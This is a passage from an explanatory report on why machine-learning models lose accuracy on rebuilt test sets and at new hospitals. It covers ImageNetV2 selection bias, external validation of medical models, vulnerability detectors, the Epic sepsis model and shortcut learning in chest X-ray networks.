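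They offer a simple model of difficulty that helps here. Give each image a difficulty t and each classifier a skill s, and suppose the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

Converting each accuracy back into its z turns 50% into 0 and 84% into about 1. On this scale, the new scores are a linear function of the old ones. If the two sets vary equally in difficulty, the slope is 1, and harder images in the new set lower every model's z by the same amount.

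On CIFAR-10, model accuracies expressed on a probit scale fall by similar amounts on the new test set: from 2.14 to 1.70 for the best network, from 1.48 to 1.03 for VGG and from 0.97 to 0.46 for the weakest model. A nearly constant increase in difficulty therefore lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points for the best model and 15 for the weakest, and overfitting isn't needed to explain the drops. However, this also means that the slope of 1.69 between original and new accuracy is mostly a product of the percentage scale, so it is weaker evidence against overfitting than it looks.

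On ImageNet, AlexNet loses 0.31 on the z scale and the best network loses 0.36, which gives a slope of about 0.94 between them instead of 1.11. If the best network had also lost 0.31, its new accuracy would have been about 1.5 points higher. That difference could come from extra overfitting or from the new images being more varied in difficulty, but it is a small part of the network's 10.7-point drop.

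A more direct check also suggests that overfitting was minor. Recht and colleagues moved the original CIFAR-10 test images into the training data, held out some of the old training images instead, and retrained VGG. Over five splits it scored between 93.5% and 94.0%, about the same as on the official test set. If its settings had suited the official test images in particular, it should have scored lower on the newly held-out ones. The same check on ImageNet with another network gave the same result. The check isn't perfect, because developers may also have chosen settings that work well on the training images.

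### Other explanations that failed

Sampling error for the 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images was about 1.2 points either way, too small to explain a drop of 8 or 9 points. Data leakage also explains little of the drop. About 8% of the original CIFAR-10 test images had near-duplicates in the training data, and most models classified nearly all of those correctly. For a model with 93% accuracy overall that got all the duplicates right, accuracy on the remaining images is (93 − 8)/0.92 = 92.4%. The duplicates therefore account for only 0.6 points of the drop.

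Recht and colleagues also tried to recover the lost accuracy. Searching for better training settings raised one network's accuracy on the new set from 85.3% to 85.8%. Adding about 1,000 of the new images to the training data raised its accuracy on the remaining new images from 84.9% to 85.1% in one trial and 85.4% in another.

They then trained networks to tell old test images from new ones, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the Amazon reviews that Ben-David and colleagues studied, accuracy dropped sharply between sources that were easy to tell apart. Here the sources were almost impossible to tell apart, at least for a network trained on 3,200 images, and accuracy still fell by up to 15 points. A team that checks for distribution shift by comparing only inputs could easily miss a change like this.

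People didn't find the new images harder. Nine graduate students labelled the hardest images from each CIFAR-10 set (about 5% of each, judged by how many models got them wrong) without knowing which set an image came from. Their average accuracy was 0.8 percentage points higher on the new images. The experiment used only 115 new images, but it suggests that the difference between the sets affected the models but not the students.

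### Three ways to choose from the same pictures

The clearest clue came from ImageNet, for which Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures, changing only the rule for choosing among them. The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, meaning that on average 71% of the crowd workers shown an image agreed that it matched its label.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, in points |
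|---|---|---|
| Match the original selection frequencies (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Any image ticked by at least 70% of workers | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten most-ticked images in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

Accuracy differs by 14 points between the top and bottom rows, which is about the range among all the neural networks in the study that improved on AlexNet. As far as the researchers could tell, every image in the three sets was correctly labelled, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain the gap.

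Selection frequency strongly predicts accuracy, and ImageNetV2's average selection frequency is similar to the original's, if not slightly higher. It is therefore puzzling that ImageNetV2 had by far the largest accuracy drop in the table.

### Noisy votes made the new images harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the two sets were not truly matched. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all workers who would tick it, and ten workers give only a rough estimate of that share. Most pictures from a Flickr search are poor examples of the class, so a Flickr picture that scores 0.75 is more likely to be a mediocre one that got extra votes by chance. An ImageNet picture with the same score has already been through one selection, so it is more likely to be a good example. Matching by score therefore pairs ImageNet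 images with new images that are worse on average.

They explain this with coins. Pile A contains trick coins that always land heads, and pile B contains fair coins. To find coins in B that behave like those in A, someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the B coins that land heads every time, about one in a thousand. These coins now have the same record as the trick coins, but over ten more flips they will average five heads. No analysis of the original ten flips can reveal the mistake, because those flips were used to choose the coins.

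They also work out the size of the bias in a simplified case. Let the true selection frequencies s in the Flickr pool follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β. Let the original dataset follow a Beta distribution with parameters α + 1 and β, which means that an image's chance of getting in was proportional to s. If researchers match on n votes per image, the new set is a mixture:

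n/(n + α + β) from the original distribution, and (α + β)/(n + α + β) from the unfiltered pool.

With α = β = 2 and ten votes per image, 10/14 of the new set, or 71%, follows the original distribution and 29% follows the pool's distribution. Suppose an image gets k votes out of ten. The matching rule accepts it with a probability proportional to 2 + k, but the correct probability is proportional to s. Since k averages 10s, the rule accepts images in proportion to 2 + 10s on average. The 10s term selects for quality as intended, but the constant 2 gives every image the same chance regardless of quality. The average s in the pool is 0.5, so the constant term makes up 2/(2 + 5) of the total, or 29%. This share would fall to 9% with 40 votes per image and would reach zero only with infinitely many votes.

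Engstrom and colleagues then collected 40 fresh votes per image from workers with a record of reliable work, showing old and new images in the same grids. The original images averaged a selection frequency of 85.2% and the ImageNetV2 images 80.7%. Both figures are higher than before, probably because the workers were more careful. More importantly, the new images went from 2 points ahead to 4.5 points behind. The bias also appears in the original votes. When the researchers matched images using half of the votes and measured the result with the other half, the chosen images were 2 to 3 points worse than they had seemed.

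One way to estimate how much of the drop in accuracy this bias explains is to reweight ImageNetV2 so that its selection frequencies match the original's, much as in importance weighting. Using the 40 votes directly cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, but 40 votes are still noisy, so some of the bias remained. The jackknife, a standard method that estimates such a bias by leaving out one voter at a time, brought the drop to 4.6 points. Fitting a statistical model to the true selection frequencies brought it to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

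The correction also changed the slope from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09). This removes the evidence that better models lose less accuracy on ImageNet, but it doesn't show the slope below 1 that strong overfitting would produce.

The 8.1 points that the correction explains are still part of the distribution gap, so Recht and colleagues were right about where most of the drop came from. They were less right to take it as a sign that classifiers are brittle even when the new data are nearly identical to the original, because most of the new difficulty on ImageNet was of a kind that human workers also noticed.

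The remaining 3.6 points could be overfitting, some other shift or more bias of the same kind. Engstrom and colleagues note that some workers select more images than others regardless of what they are shown, which their model doesn't account for. The original images have also passed two rounds of voting, years apart and perhaps by slightly different standards, while the new ones have passed only the later round. Their correction doesn't apply to CIFAR-10.1, where one researcher picked the images and there were no votes to match, so the drop there remains largely unexplained.

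### Images with more than one right answer

Part of the remaining gap on ImageNet may come from the labels. Each ImageNet test image has only one official label, so if a photograph of a desk is labelled "keyboard", a model that answers "mouse" is marked wrong even when the photograph shows both. For *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), Anzaku, Hong and colleagues had people relabel all of ImageNetV2. They found that 47.88% of the images had at least two valid labels and that models did worse on images with more labels.

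Images with several valid labels only help to explain the drop if the new set has more of them than the old one. In an earlier estimate they cite, based on a sample of 1,000 images, such images made up 34.4% of the new set and 30.0% of the old. The figures of 34.4% and 47.88% are for the same dataset, so the estimate depends heavily on who decides which labels are valid. Even if a model got every image with one label right and every image with several wrong, the difference between the sets would lower its accuracy by 4.4 points. The real effect must be a good deal smaller, and the correction for selection frequency may already include some of it.

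### Comparing images on which a model is equally confident

Anzaku, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Re-assessing accuracy degradation*, studied 564 models, 278 for CIFAR-10 and 286 for ImageNet. A classifier's confidence usually means the highest probability it gives to any class. For every new image, they looked for an old one to which the model gave the same label with confidence within one percentage point. They then compared accuracy on the matched images only. The average gap shrank by 61% on CIFAR-10.1 and 64% on ImageNetV2. They conclude that the models remain robust and that their performance degrades much less than earlier studies reported.

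A small accuracy gap after matching images by the model's confidence shows that a given level of confidence corresponds to about the same accuracy on both datasets. The model may still be much less accurate overall on the new one. For example, suppose a model's confidence is always accurate, so that it is right on 60% of the images where its confidence is 60%. Matching by confidence would then shrink the gap to zero on any new dataset, even one where the model was unsure about everything and got half the images wrong.

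The one model they describe in detail, a network called BEiT, shows what the matching leaves out:

| | Original ImageNet images | ImageNetV2 images |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 88.6% | 80.6% |
| Matched images | 90.3% | 87.7% |
| Unmatched images | 88.3% | 56.6% |

The matched and unmatched accuracies average out to 80.6% only if about 23% of the new images went unmatched. The model made about half of its ImageNetV2 errors on these unmatched images. It had low confidence on most of them, and low-confidence images are the ones that made the new test set harder.

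The result is still useful for deciding when to trust the model. If a given confidence still corresponds to the same accuracy on slightly different data, a user can infer from falling confidence that accuracy has probably dropped, and can send the doubtful cases to a person. But to know how often the model will be right on the new images, the user needs the 80.6% figure.

### Test sets that nobody could tune to

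Researchers who rebuild a test set can't fully repeat the original process. Examples collected in the original process but kept hidden give a cleaner test of overfitting, because there should be no distribution gap between them and the original test set. Recht and colleagues recommended that creators of future benchmarks keep such a set in reserve for several years.

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used since the 1990s, has a second test set because its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the other 50,000 in *Cold Case* (2019). Error rates on the reconstructed digits were slightly different, but the ranking of methods was still broadly reliable, even though researchers had been using the same 10,000 digits for some 25 years.

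Contests on the website Kaggle provide many more cases. Entrants can check their scores on one held-out set during a contest, while a second set, used only once, decides the winners. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores across more than a hundred contests in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Contests last months rather than decades, but entrants submit many times and have money and reputation at stake.

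Text benchmarks have been tested this way less often. For SQuAD, in which a model answers questions about Wikipedia passages, Miller and colleagues wrote new questions on new Wikipedia passages in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020). They found no evidence that models had overfit the original test set. When they changed the source of the passages, average scores fell by 3.8 points on newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on product reviews. These results don't settle whether the published accuracy of today's language models would hold on new questions, because the models' training data may contain the test questions. Rebuilt mathematics and coding tests address this problem.

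Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why so much reuse has done so little harm. First, researchers mostly build on clear improvements and ignore tiny ones, which limits how much they can learn about the particular test images. Second, the networks they compare are trained on the same data by similar methods and make many of the same mistakes, so there is less room to pick one that happens to suit the test set. The evidence doesn't favour either reason. Neither gives much protection to a team that tries hundreds of settings on a test set of a few dozen patients, where one version can score several points higher by chance.

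### How much small choices in collection matter

For large image benchmarks, a drop on a rebuilt test set is more likely to come from the rebuilding than from overfitting. Choices in the rebuilding that a paper might mention only briefly or omit moved accuracy by several points. Recht and colleagues finished ImageNetV2 by checking every image by hand. They removed blurred or wrong images and, in one case, replaced some of the great white shark images because half showed statues or museum models. This review raised a standard network's accuracy by about 4 points. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 points to 14.

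The people who made these choices were trying to keep everything the same, and they could check their work against the original instructions and some of the original images. A hospital or company that gathers its own test data has neither the instructions nor the images. If its result is 5 points below the published one, differences in which cases it kept and how it labelled them could explain the whole gap, so it should check those before it attributes the gap to the model.

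## Published models tested at other sites and in use

Researchers have tested enough published models at other hospitals to show how large the drop in accuracy tends to be, though a single retest can't separate its causes. In radiology, most models lose a little accuracy at a new site, and roughly one in four or five loses a lot. Outside medicine, models that look for security flaws in software have done far worse.

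### How often radiology models do worse elsewhere

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared how published algorithms performed on their developers' data and on data from elsewhere. According to the summary in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), 81% of 86 algorithms did worse on the outside data, and nearly a quarter lost 0.10 or more, as when an AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.80. If the change of data made no difference, about half the algorithms would do worse, and 81% is far more than chance would produce. However, if developers published their best runs, some of the falls may have little to do with the new hospitals.

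Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed 535 deep-learning studies from 2015 to 2019, of which 77 allowed a direct comparison. Performance dropped by 6% on average, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. Sixty of the 77 studies reported a drop of 10% or less. Because the other 17 each lost more than 10%, those 60 must have lost less than 5% on average. The 6% figure combines several measures, including AUC and the overlap between a model's outline of an organ and an expert's, so it isn't a drop in accuracy points.

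Performance fell by about a tenth or more for 22% of the models in one review and nearly a quarter in the other. The two reviews probably share some studies, so their similar results are not independent.

Suleman and colleagues looked for studies from January 2022 to June 2025 that reported results for CT and MRI models both where they were developed and at other sites, and found only six. The median drop in AUC at other sites was about 0.03. AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.90 for a model that sorts chest scans into COVID-19, influenza and normal, and from 0.95 to 0.91 for one that finds prostate cancer. The accuracy of a model for cancer that has spread to the bones fell from 92.3% to 91.1%.

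The worst result came from a model that detects neck fractures. On scans of older trauma patients, its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, while its sensitivity stayed at about 85%. This model is nearly all the evidence for Suleman and colleagues' conclusion that specificity falls most at new sites. Specificity rose in two of the other three studies that reported it and fell by one percentage point in the third.

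The way developers train a model can affect its accuracy on outside data as much as the choice of test site does. One team in the review trained a network to find multiple sclerosis lesions and added artificial lesions to its training scans. The AUC on outside data was 0.933 with the artificial lesions and 0.836 without them. Suleman and colleagues also noticed smaller drops among models trained at several centres, but this is weak evidence because there were only six studies, each on a different task.

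### Parkinson's disease, lupus and brain tumours

*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) covers 264 studies of models that recognise Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, gait, handwriting, brain scans and other data. Their median accuracy was 95.3%, which is suspiciously high. The models learn from clinicians' diagnoses, and even specialists get the diagnosis right only about 80 to 84% of the time.

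Only ten of the studies gave comparable results at home and elsewhere. Performance fell in eight and rose in two. (A fair coin tossed ten times comes down tails at least eight times about once in 18 tries, so these ten alone barely establish the direction.) The sizes differ enormously:

- A model based on electrical recordings of the brain went from 99.7% to 99.9% accuracy.
- The AUC of a model based on blood or other fluid samples fell from 0.83 to 0.72.
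- The AUC of a voice model fell from 0.98 to 0.78.
- A brain-scan model lost 29 points of accuracy on scans from another dataset.

A model that combined several kinds of data scored about 96% on two outside collections, compared with 97.5% on internal data. Good results like this one deserve some caution because several of the outside test sets came from a single institution and were small, with only 42 scans in one and 73 in another.

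*Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 studies. In the nine that tested on independent data, models averaged a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 92%, compared with 92% and 94% in the other 20. The two groups contain different models performing different tasks, so the 2-point gaps don't measure how much any one model's accuracy fell on independent data. Wang and colleagues call the difference significant, but the 95% range for sensitivity in the externally tested group, 77% to 96%, contains the whole range for the other group.

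The range of 77% to 96% describes the uncertainty about the average model. A prediction interval estimates how the next model would perform in a new setting, and for sensitivity on independent data it runs from 32% to 99%. The prediction interval is more useful to a hospital adopting a lupus model, because the hospital is getting one model.

For brain tumour models, there is no figure for the typical drop in performance. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) found 213 studies, and those that classified tumours had a mean AUC of 0.960. None of the studies reported how much performance fell with added noise, lower resolution or a change of data source.

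### The models that nobody tests elsewhere

All these averages come from the minority of studies that included an outside test.

| Review | Subject | Studies | Tested on outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | Deep learning in radiology | 535 | 32% |
| Wang and colleagues | Lupus | 29 | 31% |
| Brak and colleagues | Brain tumours on MRI | 213 | 19% |
| Pinto Neto and Pinho | Parkinson's disease | 264 | 8% |

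Those studies may differ from the rest. Kelly and colleagues suspect publication bias because so many of the published results are good on both internal and external data. A team whose model performs poorly at a second hospital can leave that result out of the paper or not publish at all. Yu and colleagues also advise caution about models that score higher on external data, because the cause may be data leakage or an unrepresentative test set. Selection could also make the usual drop in accuracy look larger than it is, if independent teams mostly retest models they already doubt, but nobody has measured how often that happens.

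For Parkinson's disease, at least, study size is another reason to expect less from untested models. Pinto Neto and Pinho found that smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy. The median study had 105 participants. The link was weak overall, clearest among studies that relied on cross-validation (splitting one dataset into training and test parts several times over), and absent among those that used a single split. Having fewer participants doesn't make a disease easier to recognise, so small cross-validated studies probably overstate their accuracy.

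If a new radiology model hasn't been tested on outside data, a reader could reasonably assume that its performance will fall by somewhat more than the 6% average drop reported by Kelly and colleagues. The averages in these reviews are little help in predicting how a Parkinson's model with 99% accuracy on 60 people would perform on new data.

### When the threshold fails and when the ranking fails

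A model can lose a lot of accuracy while still ranking patients almost as well as before. Suppose that at its original hospital a model gives healthy people outputs between 0.2 and 0.4 and sick people outputs between 0.6 and 0.7, and that it classifies anyone above 0.5 as sick. Another hospital's scanner raises every output by 0.2. Healthy people now score between 0.4 and 0.6, so the model classifies about half of them as sick. Every sick person still scores higher than every healthy one, so the AUC is 1 at both hospitals. Moving the threshold to 0.7 would restore all the lost accuracy.

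In *NeuroPlast*, Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise pneumonia on X-rays of children in Guangzhou, then tested it unchanged on a collection of X-rays assembled in Qatar and Bangladesh. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%. The network still identified 99.4% of the pneumonia cases, but it wrongly classified 40.6% of the normal X-rays as pneumonia. Its AUC on the new images was 0.949.

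Part of the fall comes from the larger share of normal images, on which the network now did badly. The three percentages are consistent only if about half the new images showed pneumonia, compared with about three in four in Guangzhou. With the Guangzhou mix, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given an accuracy of 89.4%, so the change in mix accounts for about 10 of the 18 points.

A new threshold would probably recover some of the loss but not all of it, because the network also ranked the new images less accurately. Its AUC fell from 0.996 on the original test images to 0.949 on the new ones, which means that it scored a normal image above a pneumonia image in about one pair out of 20, up from one in 250. Vaussenat and colleagues didn't try a new threshold. If the outputs in each class follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give an accuracy of about 88%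 on equal numbers of normal and pneumonia images. This estimate is rough, because the reported sensitivity and specificity don't quite fit the assumption.

The starting figure of 97.9% is also a little high. Vaussenat and colleagues reached it with a training schedule they worked out after their standard one failed on this dataset. A rule they applied to all their datasets gave 92.5%, and they present the higher figure as exploratory.

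The neck-fracture model had become worse at telling fractures from healthy bones. A lower threshold alone can't explain its drop in specificity from 94% to 70%, because that would also have produced more alarms among patients with fractures. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a threshold shift large enough to cause that drop would have raised sensitivity from 85% to about 98%, but sensitivity was only 86%.

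The skin-cancer model in the paper by Vaussenat and colleagues failed more dangerously, by missing melanomas. They trained it on photographs from Vienna, where it chose among seven diagnoses with 81.7% accuracy, and tested it on photographs from Barcelona, where accuracy fell to 65.2%. The share of melanomas it recognised fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. The overall accuracy in Vienna did not show how poorly the model recognised melanomas, because two-thirds of the images were of ordinary moles, and it was right on 95.6% of those. About 2 points of the 16.5-point drop came from having photographs of the same lesion in both the training and the test data, which inflated the Vienna accuracy.

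The paper gives no AUC for the model in Barcelona, so it is unclear whether a lower threshold for flagging melanoma would have helped there. A hospital would want to know this before rejecting or using the model, since missed melanomas can kill and false alarms lead to unnecessary check-ups.

Sometimes a model can no longer reliably rank diseased cases above healthy ones on new data. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Alhasson, Alharbi and Alluwimi (2026) trained six models to detect glaucoma in photographs of the retina. They used four public datasets and tested the models both within each dataset and across all twelve pairings of a training dataset with a different test dataset. Their combined model, which fed a network's features and hand-designed ones into a collection of decision trees, averaged an accuracy of 87.0% and an AUC of 0.897 within datasets, but 56.9% and 0.580 across them. With an AUC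 that low, even the best threshold would give an accuracy of only about 56% on equal numbers of diseased and healthy eyes, under the same bell-curve assumption. The model needs retraining or different data before its threshold is worth adjusting.

### Programs that look for security flaws

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit, such as code that writes past the end of a block of memory. Since about 2018, researchers have trained neural networks to label code as vulnerable or safe. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) examined four such detectors whose best published F1 scores ranged from 73% to 85%. Much of the code used to obtain those scores was artificial, written to illustrate known types of mistake.

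For a more realistic test, the researchers collected 18,169 functions (self-contained pieces of a program) from the Chromium browser and Debian, a version of Linux. They labelled a function vulnerable if a security patch had later changed it, as it had for 9% of them. They also used an existing dataset from FFmpeg, a video program, and Qemu, which imitates computer hardware.

They first trained each detector on its original data and tested it on the real code. Then they trained it from scratch on part of the real code and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 30 random splits.

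| Detector | Published F1 | Original training, tested on Chromium and Debian | Retrained and tested on Chromium and Debian | Retrained and tested on FFmpeg and Qemu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 85.4% | 12.2% | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| SySeVR | 85.2% | 10.4% | 30.3% | 56.0% |
| Russell and colleagues' network | 84.0% | 11.2% | 15.2% | 45.6% |
| Devign | 73.3% | 16.7% | 29.9% | 57.2% |

Across both datasets, F1 was about 73% below the published scores with the original training and about 54% below after retraining. (These are relative drops, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as 50%.)

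The second figure is more revealing because, after retraining, the training and test code came from the same projects and was labelled in the same way. If unfamiliar code had been the only problem, retraining should have brought the scores most of the way back up. Something else must have raised the published scores or lowered the new ones.

The rarity of vulnerable code lowers F1, but it explains only a small part of the gap. In VulDeePecker's original data, 31% of the examples were vulnerable, and its published scores imply that it found about 84% of them and wrongly flagged about 6% of the rest. At those rates, its F1 on the Chromium and Debian code would have been about 70%, but it was 12%, and 16% after retraining.

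Duplicates better explain VulDeePecker's drop in performance. It cuts programs into short slices and replaces the names in them with labels such as VAR1, which makes many different slices identical. After this step, 67% of the examples in its original data were duplicates, compared with 26% in the Chromium and Debian code. A network can score well on repeated examples by remembering them. Chakraborty and colleagues also found that some detectors based their answers on parts of the code unrelated to the flaw.

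"Deep Learning Based Vulnerability Detection: Are We There Yet?" doesn't show how much of the gap arises because real code is harder than textbook examples. Not every gap is due to the data, either. Devign's code wasn't public, so the paper used a reimplementation, which scored 57.2% on the same dataset as the published 73.3%. The paper also introduced ReVeal, a detector that avoids duplicates and balances vulnerable and non-vulnerable examples during training. ReVeal scored 41.3% on the Chromium and Debian code and 64.4% on FFmpeg and Qemu, better than the other detectors but well below the results earlier papers had reported.

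Their dataset included some functions twice, once as safe and once as vulnerable, because a function that looked safe when one flaw was patched could contain another that was patched later. Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024, led by a different Chakraborty) found in *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* that this had happened to 15% of the vulnerable examples. They built a replacement, Real-Vul, from ten large projects, including every function and not only those near a patch. They trained the detectors on older flaws and tested them on newer ones.

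On Real-Vul, precision fell by up to 95 percentage points and F1 by up to 91. Rarity matters a great deal here, because the test data contain 1,110 known vulnerable functions and more than 900,000 others. A detector that found 90% of the vulnerable functions and raised false alarms on 1% of the others would have a precision of about 10%. Some of those false alarms might also be real flaws that nobody has reported yet, so the researchers call the other functions "uncertain" rather than safe. The drop is therefore a fair forecast of what a programmer scanning a whole project would see, but weaker evidence that the detectors had learned nothing.

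In *From Lab to Reality*, Lu and Lagaisse (2025) collected 200 vulnerabilities in Linux and Chromium that became public from May 2025 onwards, and paired each vulnerable function with its nearly identical patched version. They tested two trained detectors, ReVeal and LineVul, and four open-weight language models (models whose weights anyone can download). Most could neither detect the flaws reliably nor tell the vulnerable version from the patched one. The rarity of vulnerable code cannot explain these failures, because one function in each pair is vulnerable.

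The same study trained four detectors on each of four older datasets and found that they transferred poorly from one to another. It also cites an attempt to reproduce nine published detectors, whose outputs varied considerably. The language models all date from before May 2025, so their failure doesn't show how current ones would perform. The evidence on the specialised detectors is stronger, because three teams using different data found that high scores on the early benchmarks depended heavily on how people had assembled them.

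### Sepsis alerts, mammograms and cleared devices

A well-known failure of a medical model in use involved a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a US company whose record-keeping software runs in many hospitals, supplied the model to alert staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. The model was a form of logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network, but the same question arises of whether its accuracy holds on new data. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents.

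Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only a third of those with sepsis. About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. With an AUC this low, changing the threshold would mostly have traded missed cases for false alarms.

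In 2022 Epic released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the original model. When they counted only scores from before doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, its ranking of patients was close to chance. The model's scores had apparently reflected some of the doctors' suspicions, through the tests and treatments they ordered.

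The gap between the AUC of 0.63 measured at Michigan and Epic's figures has no single established cause. Michigan's patients differed from those Epic used. The two also defined sepsis differently. Epic relied largely on billing codes while the Michigan team used clinical criteria, and this difference alone could change the AUC substantially.

Using a model can also change the outcomes it is tested on, which can't happen with a stored test set. If a warning leads a nurse to start antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the warning counts as a false alarm in the records. A model that prevents harm can therefore look less accurate, and the records can't show what would have happened without the warning. For some chest X-ray models, researchers have traced the cause of a drop in accuracy by experiment.

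A randomised trial can show whether a system helps. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports one from Swedish breast screening. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two procedures. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk, sent most to one radiologist and the highest-scoring to two, and marked suspicious areas.

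Screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the usual procedure. False alarm rates were similar, at 1.5% and 1.4%, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do with the software. The women were assigned to the two procedures at random, so differences between them can't explain the result. The trial measured radiologists and software working together, so it doesn't show whether the software alone was as accurate as its earlier tests had suggested, though this hardly matters for a screening programme.

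By late 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 691 medical devices that use AI or machine learning, most of them for radiology, according to a count cited by Suleman and colleagues. A 2026 analysis of 1,357 cleared AI devices found that only three had been evaluated on patient-centred outcomes, meaning results that patients would notice, such as longer survival or fewer complications. Buyers of the other devices have to rely mostly on how well the output matched reference labels, and should ask which hospitals the device was tested at.

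## Experiments that show which cues a model relied on

Retesting a model at another hospital rarely shows why it does worse there. Researchers can learn more by changing one cue in the data and keeping the rest the same. Such experiments have shown that some X-ray models partly recognised the hospital instead of the disease. They have also shown that a network that seemed to read brain signals largely relied on the order in which people had viewed pictures.

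### How a shortcut forms

Training rewards a network for using any cue that helps predict the label, whether it is a cloudy lung or a letter printed in the corner of an X-ray. Suppose a hospital prints a P on X-rays from its portable scanner, which staff use for patients too ill to leave their beds. Half the X-rays have the letter, and 80% of those show pneumonia, compared with 10% of the others. A network that predicts pneumonia only when the letter is present, and always when it is, would be right on 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 90% = 85% of the X-rays.

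The network will also be right on about 85% of the hospital's test X-rays, even if none of the test patients were in the training data, because those X-rays have the same letter for the same reason. But at a hospital that prints a P on every X-ray, the network would diagnose pneumonia in everyone. The letter is a shortcut, because its link to pneumonia holds only at the first hospital.

### Telling the hospital from the X-ray

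*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

Researchers who trained networks to detect pneumonia also trained one to identify the source of an X-ray. It correctly identified more than 99.9% of those from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and 95.6% of those from Indiana. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right, which differed between hospitals. But the network didn't need the token, since an average of 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% certainty.

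A network could tell without error whether an image came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The two used scanners from different makers, and the hospital stored one maker's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

Knowing a patient's hospital helps a great deal in predicting pneumonia when disease rates differ so much. Ranking patients by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the two hospitals' combined test set. A pneumonia network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on that set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. The combined AUC is higher because in nearly three-quarters of the pairs used to calculate it, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without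 is from the NIH. A doctor at either hospital only has to compare patients from that hospital, so the single-hospital AUCs are the useful ones.

To test whether the difference in disease rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The datasets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. The third column below is calculated from the rates, and the last two give the AUC of a network trained on each dataset.

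| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | New X-rays from both hospitals | X-rays from Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on new X-rays from the same two hospitals. On the Indiana X-rays, the network did best after training on the balanced dataset and worst after training on the most lopsided one. The Indiana figures are uncertain by about 0.09 either way, because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia. The rise in the fourth column is much more certain, and it is what would mislead a reader of the published result.

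### Swapping the markers on COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams published networks that seemed to detect the disease accurately from chest X-rays. Many of these teams took all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections separated the two classes perfectly.

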